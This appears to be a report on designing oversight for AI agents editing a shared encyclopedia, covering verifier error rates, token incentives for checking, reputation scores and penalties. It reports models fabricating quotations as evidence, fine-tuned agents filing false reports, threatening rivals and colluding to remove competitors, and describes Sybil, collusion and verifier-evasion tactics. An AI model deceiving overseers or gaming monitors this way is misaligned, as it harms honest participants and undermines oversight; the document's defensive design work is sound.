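Random sampling also gives an unbiased but rough estimate of how common violations are. If volunteers carefully check 200 random edits and find four violations, the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 5%.

Language-model verifiers need a safeguard against invented evidence. When Dai and colleagues asked three models to quote the passages behind their answers about agents' logs, between 4% and 15% of the quotations didn't appear in the material. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that came from something other than the agent's own words. The encyclopedia should therefore require a model to quote the sentence that supports an edit, and use an ordinary program to confirm that the source contains it.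 Someone may still have to decide whether the quotation supports the claim.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate verifier can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose participants make 1,000 edits, 2% of which break a rule, and a verifier catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 5% of compliant edits. It would correctly flag 18 edits and wrongly flag 49.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
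|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that break a rule | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Compliant edits | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags, about 27%, are correct. If the encyclopedia penalised every flagged edit automatically, nearly three-quarters of its penalties would go to participants who had done nothing wrong.

In general, if a share *b* of edits break a rule, and the verifier flags a share *t* of those and a share *f* of compliant edits, the share of flags that are correct is

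*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When the encyclopedia's rules work better, fewer edits break them, and a larger share of flags are false. The same verifier's flags would be correct 82% of the time in a group where 20% of edits broke a rule, but only about 3.5% of the time if violations fell to 0.2%.

The solution is to use the verifier's flags to choose which edits get a second check. Suppose a volunteer reviews the 67 flagged edits and, like the verifier, catches 90% of violations and wrongly condemns 5% of compliant edits. If the two stages make independent errors, the volunteer confirms about 16 of the 18 correct flags and two or three of the 49 mistaken ones, so about 87% of the resulting penalties are deserved. At ten minutes an edit, this takes 11 hours, compared with 167 to review every edit.

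The second stage reduces the share of violations caught from 90% to 81%. By the earlier formula, the penalty needed to deter a violation that gains 10 rises only from 11.8 to 12.4. Meanwhile, the risk of a penalty for a compliant edit falls from 5% to 0.25%. The encyclopedia can hold back a flagged edit until the volunteer decides, and can easily release it if the flag was wrong.

This works less well if volunteers tend to trust the verifier. The encyclopedia could mix some unflagged edits into the queue without labelling them, so that volunteers have to judge each one for themselves. This would probably find few of the verifier's misses, because a random sample of 100 unflagged edits would include one of the two missed violations only about one time in five.

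Dai and colleagues report measured error rates from a harder task, in which readers had to spot a single careful alteration in an agent's log without a second log to compare it with. The last column applies the formula above to a collection in which 2% of logs are altered.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged | Correct flags if 2% are altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 17% |
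| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 4% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% | 7% |

The gap between the first two rates is almost the same for Claude (44 points) and Gemini (43), so by the earlier formula either could deter violations with about the same penalty. But Gemini would flag eight times as many honest participants. Choosing the verifier that catches the most violations would create the most work for an encyclopedia's volunteers. Newer models may do better, and the comparison with people suggests that human review isn't necessarily more accurate.

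### Paying for checks with tokens

Checking benefits everyone, so each participant is tempted to leave it to others. Fines could fund checking, but an operator can avoid them by leaving and returning under a new name. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed rewarding checkers with tokens that participants need in order to post. They describe the mechanism in more detail in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*.

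In their game, the system picks one participant at random each round to submit something, such as an edit. Publishing it is worth 1 to that participant, and checking it costs the checker an amount *α* between 0 and 1. In the first version of the game, participants break rules only by accident, in a share *b* of submissions. A round then works like this:

1. The submitter pays one token, which goes to a random participant whose balance is below the maximum.
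2. Participants with fewer than *k* tokens volunteer to check the edit, and the system chooses one at random.
3. If the checker finds no violation, the system publishes the edit and the checker earns nothing.
4. If the checker finds a violation, the system discards the edit. A random participant with at least 1/*b* tokens gives the checker 1/*b* tokens.

If 2% of edits break a rule, a checker earns 50 tokens for finding a violation, so each check earns one token on average, the same as the price of submitting an edit. Tokens pass between participants, which keeps the total constant. Hardly anyone would need to check if there were too many tokens, and people couldn't afford to post if there were too few. A random participant pays the reward. If violations are accidental, everyone pays the same on average as if violators had paid, even though the arrangement looks unfair.

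Alechina and colleagues proved that with enough participants who care enough about the future, some threshold *k* gives an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. In that equilibrium, every edit is checked and the system publishes no violations, which is perfect enforcement. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the tokens quickly settled into the distribution the theory requires. In another equilibrium, nobody ever volunteers, so the encyclopedia would need to establish the habit of checking early.

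Perfect enforcement is impossible if participants break rules deliberately. If every edit were checked, nobody would submit a bad one. But checkers earn tokens only by finding violations, so they would stop checking, and breaking the rules would become profitable again.

The system does best by leaving some edits unchecked. Suppose publishing a bad edit is worth *κ* to the submitter, compared with 1 for a good one. If the system checks edits with probability 1 − 1/*κ*, a bad edit gets through with probability 1/*κ* and is worth 1 on average, the same as a good one. For *κ* = 5, the system has to check 80% of edits. This is a lot of checking, but the mechanism needs no penalty that an operator could escape, because a violator loses only the rejected edit.

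Since participants are now indifferent between good and bad edits, the system has to steer them towards a small violation rate that it can tolerate, *β*\*. It pays 1/*β*\* tokens for each violation found and checks edits with probability

1 − *β*\*/(*βκ*)

where *β* is the violation rate so far. With *κ* = 5 and a target of 1%, the system checks 80% of edits when the rate is on target, 90% when the rate is 2%, and only 60% when it is 0.5%. At the target, ten edits in 1,000 break a rule, and the checkers catch eight of them. The designers can make the target as small as they like, but not zero.

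Awkwardly, the system needs occasional violations to keep its checkers interested. The encyclopedia could instead plant faulty edits that it never publishes and reward people for finding them, though the proofs don't cover this variation.

The mechanism also assumes that a check always finds a violation and that the checker can quickly prove it. This is realistic for a wrong population figure, because the checker can point to the census table. The mechanism still requires knowing who operates each account. The tokens from submissions go to random accounts, so an operator with fifty idle accounts would collect fifty shares.

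### Rewarding judgements that nobody can prove

A checker can't produce a short proof that an article isn't neutral. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, adapted the token system to rules that require judgement, using Wikipedia as one example. They used peer prediction, which rewards people based on how their reports compare with those of others who judged the same thing. People who look carefully will usually agree, so agreement can be evidence of honest effort even when nobody knows the right answer.

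A randomly chosen committee votes on each edit, which passes if more than half accept it. The committee members and the submitter then exchange tokens:

| Member's vote | Committee accepts the edit | Committee rejects the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | No payment | Member pays 1 token |
| Unacceptable | Member pays 1 token | Member receives the reward |

The reward is (1 − *b*)/*b* tokens, minus a small correction for the committee's errors. If 2% of edits are bad (*b* = 0.02) and each member of a ten-person committee misjudges 10% of edits, the reward is about 49 tokens. Judging honestly then earns a member the most, about 0.8 tokens per edit on average. Voting "acceptable" without looking loses 0.02, and voting "unacceptable" without looking roughly breaks even.

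With these numbers, someone who wants to obstruct the encyclopedia can vote against everything at almost no cost in tokens. Because the submitter pays the rewards, a unanimous rejection costs them nearly 490 tokens. Participants who can't cover that amount can't submit anything, which would exclude most newcomers.

Unlike the earlier version, this one can entirely remove the incentive for deliberate violations. Checkers still have violations to find because participants sometimes misjudge their own edits. If participants correctly predict whether an edit is acceptable 95% of the time, and the committee makes few errors, honesty is the better strategy unless a bad edit is worth about 19 times as much as a good one. Some violations will still get past the committee. Enlarging it can't always fix this, because taking part stops being worthwhile once the members' combined effort outweighs the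 value of an edit.

Alechina and colleagues reduce this work by starting with five members and adding five more only if fewer than four of the first five agree. If each member is wrong 10% of the time, this takes an average of about 5.4 members per edit instead of ten. They put the chance of a wrong decision below 0.05%, but under their voting rule it is about 0.06% for bad edits and 0.17% for good ones. The rate is higher for good edits because a tie counts as a rejection. Both rates are still low enough for most purposes.

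Choosing committees at random also makes collusion difficult. If ten of 500 volunteers are colluding, the chance that two or more of them sit together on a ten-member committee is less than 1.5%. But an operator who controls 100 of the 500 accounts would get at least two seats about 63% of the time. The protection therefore depends on limiting how many accounts one operator can have.

Peer prediction rewards agreement, so it would reward copies of the same language model for the errors they share. Committees should therefore mix people with agents that run on different models. Even then, it is also an equilibrium for every member to vote "acceptable" without checking. Alechina and colleagues expect honest checking to prevail because most participants want the rules upheld. That is plausible for Wikipedia's volunteers, but Tewolde and colleagues found that language models often fail to reach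 a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists.

### The cost and speed of checking

Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, treats trust as a way to save the work of checking. The paper applies Promise Theory, which models people and machines as autonomous agents that can make promises only about their own behaviour. An agent that depends on someone else's promise first estimates how reliable they are, and then decides how often to check on them. Burgess gives the rate of checking as

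*v* = √(2(Δ*V* − *R*)/*ρ*)

where Δ*V* is how far the other party falls short of the reliability needed, *R* is the risk the agent is willing to accept, and *ρ* is a scaling factor. If the shortfall is no larger than the accepted risk, the agent doesn't need to check at all. If *R* is zero, a shortfall four times as large only doubles the rate.

The formula is based on an analogy with kinetic energy, so it assumes that the effort of checking rises with the square of the checking rate. For volunteers, though, checking twice as many edits probably takes about twice as long. The encyclopedia shouldn't use the formula to calculate an exact rate, but it should still follow the underlying advice to check the library's agent less often as the agent's record improves and to decide in advance how much risk to accept.

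Delegation makes checking harder. Burgess shows that the work needed for full assurance grows with the square of the number of intermediaries, because everyone in the chain has to promise everyone else to play their part. Going from three parties to six raises the number of these relationships from three to 15. If the hotel company's agent passes work to other agents, the encyclopedia would do better to hold one registered operator responsible for the whole chain than to verify every link.

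Agents could take over some of the monitoring by reporting on one another. Burgess thinks this can succeed where trust is already high, but warns that elsewhere it can lead to bullying or come under the control of a central authority.

People and machines also work at very different speeds. Machines can monitor each other almost without limit, but an agent waiting for a person's approval may classify the person as unreliable and go elsewhere. Burgess suggests artificial agents may need rate limits so that they don't outpace what people intend.

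At the earlier error rates, an agent making twenty edits a minute would set off about 80 flags an hour. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, one hour of the agent's work creates more than 13 hours of human review. A single volunteer could keep up with only about 90 edits an hour, or one every 40 seconds. The encyclopedia should therefore base its speed limits on how much time its reviewers have, and raise them only when more people volunteer or the verifier makes fewer mistakes.

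## Weighing reports and scoring reputation

Reviewers find more violations in the same time when other participants tell them where to look. The library's agent might notice that the hotel company's agent has cited a brochure that doesn't support its text, and report the edit. But the hotel company's agent can also falsely accuse a rival resort's agent of breaking the rules. A false report takes seconds to write and may get a competitor removed, so the encyclopedia has to decide how far to trust each reporter.

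### Agents that report their rivals

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this problem in three simulated environments. Language-model agents competed in each for 15 rounds and could report one another:

- **Social media marketing.** Between 16 and 64 agents each advertise a product. Every round, 64 simulated users vote for their favourite post, and each vote is worth a point. The norms, adapted from Meta's advertising rules, forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
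- **Competing chatbots.** Agents meet in pairs and answer the same request. Five simulated users vote on the answers, and the winner gets a point. The norms come from OpenAI's policies.
- **A fishery.** Between 4 and 20 agents each take up to 100 fish a round from a lake that starts with 3,000. The stock regrows, but if it falls below 100 the fishery collapses and nobody earns anything more. The norms require sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

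The only penalty was removal, after which an agent earned nothing. Half the agents in each population were "good", meaning they were supposed to comply with the norms, and half were "bad".

Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned some agents to be bad on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to the marketing, chatbot and fish environments used in the tests. The good agents in those runs had the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. In other runs, they used prompts to make agents bad. The mildest prompt told agents to win at all costs, a second hinted that removing competitors would help, and a third explicitly told them to use reports to remove competitors. Testing these four kinds of bad agent in three environments gave 12 settings.

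At first, the system immediately removed any agent that was reported. The fine-tuned bad agents broke the norms far more often than the good ones, although they had been instructed to comply. In the marketing and chatbot environments, they also filed many false reports, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. One bad agent wrote in its reasoning that "it's always good to eliminate competition". Nobody had trained these agents to misuse reports or suggested it to them. A few also sent private messages threatening competitors or asking other agents to report someone. The main results held when Ye and Steinhardt repeated the experiment with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B.

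### Why the fishery was different

In the fishery, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because the agents report whoever they benefit from removing. An agent that fishes gains most from removing whoever takes the most fish, and that agent is usually breaking the norms. A marketing agent, by contrast, gains votes when any competitor is removed, whether or not that competitor broke a rule.

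This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since removing a restrained fisher also leaves more fish for everyone else. Agents in the fishery could also see what all the others had caught, which makes accurate reports easier to write. This visibility probably isn't a full explanation either, because showing marketing agents more of each other's posts didn't reduce their false reports.

Prompted agents behaved differently. Even those told only to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishery that most agents were gone within three rounds. A shared resource therefore seems to encourage honest reporting only among agents that recognize their own interests.

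The encyclopedia contains both situations. Two resorts that compete for the same tourists resemble the marketing agents, while the library and the history teacher mainly want accurate articles and would be worse off if they drove away the people who write them. Reviewers should be more suspicious when a report comes from a direct competitor of the accused participant. Ye and Steinhardt suggest building this suspicion into the scoring but have not tested it.

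### Five ways to act on a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. The first removes everyone who is reported. The second, called Checked, uses a small language model to verify each report. The verifier reads the reporter's reason and the accused agent's last three rounds of actions, and the system removes the accused only if the verifier finds a clear violation. But every report still requires a check, and an agent whose report fails can file another in the next round.

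The third mechanism, Backfire, removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report. This stops repeat offenders, but it also removes an honest agent that makes one mistake or whose accurate report the verifier misjudges.

The fourth, RepVote, gives each reporter a reputation score based on *v* valid reports and *f* false ones:

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

A new reporter starts with a score of 2/3, as if two of three earlier reports had been valid. When an agent reports someone, the system adds the reporter's score to a running total for the accused. The verifier checks the accusation only when that total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but an agent with a poor record must repeat the accusation in later rounds or have others make it too. After the check, the system updates the scores of everyone who contributed and resets the total.

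RepVote is symmetric, because a false report counts as much as a valid one. An asymmetric version multiplies each false report by a penalty factor *k*, which Ye and Steinhardt set to 3. The fifth mechanism, EscRepVote, also makes each false report count for more than the last:

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

The first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9. The table shows what happens to a reporter with four valid and four false reports. The last column gives the maximum number of false reports that a reporter could include among 300 reports without ending below the starting score.

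| Updating | Score after 4 valid and 4 false reports | Reports at that score needed to trigger a check | False reports possible in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 6/11 = 0.55 | 2 | 100 |
| Asymmetric | 6/19 = 0.32 | 3 | 42 |
| Escalating | 6/37 = 0.16 | 5 | 9 |

### Mixing true reports with false ones

Symmetric updating lets a dishonest agent gain credibility for its false reports by also filing true ones. The hotel company's agent could keep its score at 2/3 indefinitely by reporting two genuine violations, such as citations that don't support their sentences, for every false report against the rival resort.

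If a share *p* of an agent's reports is false, its symmetric score settles at 1 − *p*. Its asymmetric score settles at (1 − *p*) / (1 + (*k* − 1)*p*), so an agent that lies half the time ends up at 0.25 instead of 0.5 and stays there however long it continues at that rate. Under escalation, the credit for valid reports grows in proportion to their number, while the penalty grows with roughly the square of the number of false ones, so any steady mixture of the two drives the score towards zero.

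"Any steady mixture" includes honest mistakes. A volunteer who is wrong 5% of the time has a score of 0.68 after 100 reports, but only 0.20 after 1,000. This hardly matters in a simulation that lasts 15 rounds, but an encyclopedia that used the formula for years would eventually ignore its most active reporters.

One remedy is to count only each participant's latest 100 reports. The volunteer's score would then stay at about 0.68. The hotel company's agent could keep filing about 5 false reports in every 100, compared with 14 under asymmetric updating and 33 under symmetric updating. It could still lie as often as the volunteer makes honest mistakes, which is hard to prevent with a score that counts only whether reports are right or wrong.

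### How the mechanisms performed

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by comparing, round by round, the share of violators it removed with the share of compliant agents it removed. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. A score of 2 means the mechanism removed roughly twice as many violators as random removal would have while removing the same number of compliant agents.

The policy of removing everyone who was reported had a score below 1 in five of the 12 settings. Checking reports before removing anyone did better in 11 settings and about the same in the other, so even a small verifier was useful.

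Removing false reporters was the best mechanism in five settings, all of which used prompts that hinted at or demanded abuse of the reports. It scored 6.83 against chatbots with the most explicit prompt, because agents that constantly file false reports are soon removed. But it scored only 0.72 against the fine-tuned chatbots, which was worse than chance and the lowest score of any mechanism.

Escalating reputation ranked first in four of the 12 settings, second in seven and a close third in one. Its lowest score was 1.77. It used less computation on verification than checking every report did in eight settings, with the difference ranging from 37% less to 71% more across all 12.

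No mechanism worked best in every case, so the choice depends on what the encyclopedia's administrators know about their opponents. If one group is flooding the site with false reports, temporarily removing false reporters could work very well. Administrators who don't know what to expect would do better with escalation, which never removes anyone merely for filing a false report.

The ranking is more reliable than the exact scores. In a smaller test by Ye and Steinhardt, with four runs per setting, the score in one setting was 3.13 at a penalty factor of 3, 6.61 at 5, and 3.64 at 7. They attribute jumps like this to random variation. A factor of 3 was best in six of the nine settings, and a factor of 1 was never best.

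### What the simulations leave out

Language models played the users in the marketing and chatbot environments, and their votes may differ from real customers' choices. Ye and Steinhardt also divided agents into good and bad, whereas an operator such as the hotel company might follow most rules and break one that reduces its bookings. None of the bad agents tried to attack the verifier, for example by writing text meant to mislead it. If such an attack worked, false reports would count as valid and raise the attacker's score.

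Another language model supplied the verdicts used as ground truth for measuring success. It agreed with a more expensive model on 81% to 89% of the agents, but missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that model found.

The agents also received very little feedback. They could see who had been removed but not why, and they never learned whose reports had failed. The results therefore show how well each mechanism filters reports, but they are little evidence of whether a falling score would lead an agent to stop lying.

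A deposit would give reporters a more direct reason to be honest. In *Breaking the Secret* (2026), a scheme for exposing collusion among robots, reporters forfeit a deposit if the system rejects their report. If removing a rival is worth 50 to the hotel company, and the encyclopedia's verifier wrongly accepts one false report in ten, a false report gains the company 5 on average. A deposit of about 5.6 would make it unprofitable. An honest reporter whose reports fail 5% of the time would lose about 0.28 per report. This is much milder than removal, but some volunteers would probably stop reporting if they had to risk money.

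### Older ways of weighing opinions

The formula in RepVote belongs to a family that is more than 20 years old. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, combined positive and negative feedback about traders in online markets. With *r* units of positive feedback and *s* of negative, a trader's expected chance of behaving well is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The beta reputation system scores a trader by adding one to the number of good transactions and dividing by the total number of transactions plus two. A trader with seven good transactions and one bad one scores 8/10 = 0.8, and a newcomer with no transactions scores 1/2 = 0.5. The system is named after the beta distribution, which statisticians use to describe uncertainty about a probability.

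Jøsang and Ismail also discount each opinion according to the rater's record. Under their formula, ten positive ratings count as four if the rater has eight good marks and no bad ones, but as only about 1.2 if the rater also has eight bad marks.

A year later, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, applied this idea to a whole network at once. They wanted to stop people from spreading fake files on file-sharing networks. Each participant divides one unit of trust among the others, based on the files it has received from them. The algorithm then repeatedly recalculates everyone's trust by weighting each opinion by the trust of whoever holds it:

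new trust = (1 − *a*) × (trust received from others) + *a* × (starting trust)

Only a few participants, such as the network's founders, have starting trust. The constant *a*, between 0 and 1, keeps some trust flowing back to them. If fifty accounts belonging to the hotel company trust only each other, and nobody else trusts them, their combined trust shrinks by a share *a* at every step until almost none is left.

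In simulations where malicious participants acted alone and made up as much as 70% of the network, only about 10% of downloads were fake. Honest participants' mistakes would have caused about half of that anyway.

The company can gain more trust if some of its accounts behave well. Suppose *a* is 0.1 and one account earns trust from honest editors through careful work. If it passes that trust to the other accounts, and they keep it circulating among themselves, the group ends up with ten times as much trust as an honest account with the same endorsements. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues similarly found that EigenTrust resisted three kinds of group attack but did poorly when two kinds of malicious participant worked together.

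In the fishery experiment, agents that broke the fishing norms still filed mostly accurate reports, which contradicts Kamvar and colleagues' assumption that participants who share honest files will probably also give honest opinions. The encyclopedia should therefore keep one score for a participant's edits and another for its reports. Otherwise, the hotel company's agent could spend a month correcting opening hours and use the resulting trust to accuse its rival.

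People use ratings strategically too. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* (Yu and Singh, 2002) cites earlier research in which eBay ratings were almost always positive. Buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were also closely correlated, which suggests that people returned favours and retaliated. The encyclopedia could discourage retaliation by hiding the reporter's name from the accused, as Ye and Steinhardt's simulations did, while still showing the accused the evidence.

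### Judging authors by whether their edits last

A wiki can also score its authors without asking anyone for an opinion. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Pye (2008), in *Robust Content-Driven Reputation*, built on a system in which authors gain reputation when their changes survive and lose it when other editors undo them. The system compares an article before an edit, just after it, and after someone else's later edit. The quality of the edit is

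(distance from old to later version − distance from edited to later version) / (size of the edit)

Distance here means roughly how much text an editor would have to change to turn one version into the other. Suppose the library's agent changes 10 words. The old version was 12 words away from the later version, and the edited version is 4 words away. The quality is (12 − 4)/10 = 0.8, so the agent gains reputation. If another editor had undone the whole change, the quality would have been −1.

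A person with two accounts can cheat this system. One account deletes an article, and the other immediately restores it. Later editors build on the restored text, so the second account gets credit for a large and lasting improvement. The first account loses reputation, but the person can abandon that account. In a variation of the attack, several accounts build on a worthless edit until the system stops comparing it with newer versions.

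Chatterjee and colleagues prevent this by capping the gain, so that an edit can't raise its author's reputation above that of the people who wrote the earlier and later versions used to judge it. If the deleting account has a reputation of 3, the restoring account can't use that deletion to rise above 3. However, if everyone starts low, nobody can rise. The final design therefore lifts the cap for edits that have gone long enough without a negative judgement. On a sample of the French Wikipedia with 100,000 articles and 56 million revisions, these protections didn't make the scores worse at predicting whether an author's future edits would last.

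This method suits the encyclopedia because false accusations don't affect anyone's score. An author can lower a rival's score only by undoing the rival's work, and loses reputation if others restore it. But the method's guarantees depend on enough people reading and editing each page. If nobody noticed a misleading sentence about a little-known resort, it could last for years, and its author would gain reputation because it lasted.

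### Limits on Sybil-proof reputation

Scores that rely on opinions also need honest participants to outnumber dishonest ones. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) simulated agents that gave honest members of a community the lowest possible rating. The slander had almost no effect until the slanderers approached half of the raters, when nearly all the honest agents suddenly got bad reputations. An operator that can open accounts freely can reach that share alone by creating enough fake raters, which is known as a Sybil attack.

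No formula that treats all accounts alike can fully solve this. Traupman summarises a proof that any symmetric reputation system, in which swapping participants' names wouldn't change the scores, is open to Sybil attacks. An attacker can create a fake copy of the whole community, including all its ratings. Because the two patterns of ratings are identical, the system has to give the copy of the most trusted member the same score as the original.

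A system can avoid this by trusting some accounts from the start, as EigenTrust does, or by calculating scores from each participant's own point of view. The encyclopedia could start by trusting a few editors whom the community elects. This isn't always enough. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on a method related to EigenTrust. The attacker needs only one fake account, which exchanges very large endorsements with the attacker's main account.

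Stannat and colleagues also corrected a broader result about systems in which participants do work for one another. Seuken and Parkes had argued that any such system with three reasonable properties would let an attacker obtain unlimited work in return for none. Stannat and colleagues showed that Seuken and Parkes had left out the real work that someone on the attacker's side must do first. After including that work, they found conditions under which an attacker's profit can't exceed a fixed multiple of its contribution. Under those conditions, the hotel company might still get more trust than it deserves, but it couldn't gain unlimited trust from one week's honest editing.

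However, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a system with a very strong guarantee of correctness under extremely pessimistic assumptions. The impossibility results therefore rule out certain kinds of system but not every useful one.

The encyclopedia's reviewers can also open the cited source, a defence that these purely opinion-based systems lack. If the source supports the rival resort's sentence, fifty accounts that say otherwise are wrong, though they can still waste the reviewers' time.

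### Newcomers and forgiveness

In EscRepVote, every new account starts with enough reputation to trigger a check. If the hotel company opened fifty accounts and had each accuse a different participant, reviewers would have to do fifty checks before any score fell.

If newcomers started at 1/3 instead, a single newcomer's report would no longer trigger a check, but the history teacher could never prove herself. EigenTrust has the same problem, because newcomers start with no trust and nobody would download from them. Kamvar and colleagues solved it by giving participants with no trust a 10% chance of selection. The encyclopedia could likewise check a random tenth of the reports that newcomers file alone. The fifty accusations would then lead to about five checks. The company could raise the number of checks to at least 25 by having its accounts accuse people in pairs, which is another reason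 to count operators instead of accounts.

This is milder than the dues newcomers face in Friedman and Resnick's model, where established players sometimes exploit them. The teacher's early reports get less attention, but nobody mistreats her.

Participants with bad records also need a way to restore their reputations. *MiniRep* (2026), a method for combining answers from several agents, reduces an agent's influence after suspicious behaviour and restricts it for three tasks. The agent regains its influence after giving enough answers that raise no suspicion. *MiniRep* doesn't count an answer that the software can't read as evidence of bad intent. It would be sensible for the encyclopedia to treat badly formatted reports the same way, since bad formatting doesn't make a report false.

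Random checks matter here too, since an agent that nobody checks can't show that it has improved. They also help confirm that an agent is dishonest. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, methods that kept sending some work to low-rated agents caught liars almost perfectly, because each task produced new evidence.

Some complaints should be forgiven automatically because some will always be mistaken. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied a simulated marketplace where sellers' claims can't be checked and buyers' complaints are the only evidence. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Each round, a seller regains a tenth of any lost reputation, then loses an amount equal to half the complaint rate. A perfectly honest seller's score settles at 0.75 instead of 1. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise only the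 part of the complaint rate above a threshold, which they set slightly above the normal rate of mistakes. The encyclopedia could do the same with readers' complaints about an editor, but it would have to estimate the threshold from editors who are probably honest, which works only while such editors are common.

### A changed model behind an old name

A reputation score is based on an account's past behavior, but an operator can replace the model behind the account overnight. ElSalamouny (2009) points out that the beta model assumes each participant has a fixed probability of behaving well. This assumption is doubtful for people and more so for agents whose operators regularly change their software.

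A long record makes the problem worse. An agent with 1,000 good edits and no bad ones would have to make more than 1,000 bad edits before its beta score fell below 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail deal with this by multiplying all earlier feedback by a forgetting factor whenever new feedback arrives. With a factor of 0.9, seven bad edits in a row bring the score below 0.5, even after a long, perfect record.

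The same factor would let a dishonest agent recover after seven good edits, so it could alternate between good and bad edits. The encyclopedia should make scores fall faster than they recover, for example by forgetting good conduct sooner than bad. Even then, reviewers have to notice the bad edits. In the simulations in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, some agents turned bad. The system detected 95% of them before the runs ended, and it detected the rest when the runs were longer.

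Operators could also declare when they change models. Suppose an agent has filed 200 valid reports and two false ones, which gives it a RepVote score of 0.99. If the encyclopedia cut that record to a tenth of its weight after a change of model, the score would still be 0.95. Ten false reports in a row would then reduce it to 0.66, compared with 0.94 if the record had kept its full weight. An honest operator loses very little by declaring a change, so the rule should be easy to accept. Forgetting would still be necessary for operators who change models without saying so.

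Some operators will build a good reputation to exploit it. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes the decision behind such schemes as a trade-off between the future income from a good reputation and the immediate gain from cheating.

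One protection, which Jøsang and Ismail's system allows, is to give more weight to feedback from valuable transactions. An agent that has corrected a hundred opening hours should gain little freedom to rewrite the article on a beach's water quality. Yang and colleagues instead penalize sellers with better reputations more heavily. They reason that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully and so complain less often. At their settings, a seller with a perfect score loses 4.6 times as much reputation as one with a score near zero for the same excess complaints. They had to assume how quickly scrutiny declines as reputation rises, because it can't be observed in the marketplace. In the encyclopedia, it could be measured by checking a random sample of edits from trusted accounts.

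A central score of this kind also requires little of the agents. Tewolde and colleagues found that language models often misused their partners' records when deciding whether to cooperate, but here the encyclopedia's software interprets the record.

### Scores from other sites

The library's agent may already have years of good conduct on other sites when it first joins the encyclopedia. If the encyclopedia accepted records from other sites, the agent would avoid a slow start, and agents with bad records would find them harder to escape. The encyclopedia could treat each site as a rater and apply Jøsang and Ismail's discount. Ten good marks from a site with a short, clean record of reliable recommendations would then count as perhaps four.

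But the evidence has to be independent. If a forum bases its score on the encyclopedia's, and the encyclopedia then imports the forum's score, both will count the same good edits twice. Importing the underlying counts and their sources would avoid this.

A good record on one site may also reflect different qualities from those that matter on another. A code repository's score might show that an agent's programs pass their tests, which is weak evidence that it represents sources fairly. The hotel company could choose to build its reputation on whichever site checks least. Sharing records also spreads mistakes, so one site's wrong verdict could shut an honest operator out of many others, with no single place to appeal.

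Privacy limits what sites can share. If each community gives a participant a separate identifier, as Friedman and Resnick proposed, nobody can link the records unless the participant agrees. Participants would then reveal their good records and hide their bad ones. The encyclopedia could reasonably let a good outside record raise a new agent's starting score from 1/3 to 2/3, so that reviewers check its first report. The agent should have to earn anything higher through its conduct on the encyclopedia.

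## Choosing penalties that affect an autonomous agent

A bad reputation score or a confirmed violation matters only if it has consequences. The hotel company's agent has no attachment to its account, so the encyclopedia has to choose penalties that don't depend on such attachment.

### What a penalty can change

A penalty can work by removing an agent's opportunities, factoring into its decisions, shaping its later training or prompting its operator to act, but any of these can fail.

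| What the penalty changes | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | The encyclopedia blocks the account | The operator starts a copy under another name |
| Calculations | The agent expects to lose a deposit, so it leaves the sewage spill in the article | Its instructions mention only bookings, or it has no memory of earlier penalties |
| Training | The developer trains the next version to avoid edits that broke rules | The encyclopedia has no control over training |
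| The operator's conduct | The hotel manager rewrites the agent's instructions | Nobody reads the warning, or the bookings are worth more than the penalty |

Taking away opportunities is the most dependable of these penalties because it works even on an agent that doesn't understand it. But if the operator restarts the same model with the same instructions under a new name, the only penalty is having to get a new identity.

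An agent can take a penalty into account only if it knows about the penalty, plans ahead, and has a goal that the penalty would hinder. An agent that starts each session without any memory of earlier ones doesn't know about yesterday's warning. The encyclopedia could address this by including the account's current standing in its reply to every edit request.

A short statement may work better than a full history. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B played a prisoner's dilemma without reasoning step by step. It cooperated 99% of the time when it was shown one earlier round, but only 25% of the time when it was shown 80. Gemma-3-12B and two Llama models cooperated almost every time, regardless of how many rounds they were shown.

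Changing an agent through training takes much longer and depends on the developer, who may have no connection with the hotel company. It can also backfire. If the developer penalises only the violations that checkers caught, the next version may learn to avoid the checkers.

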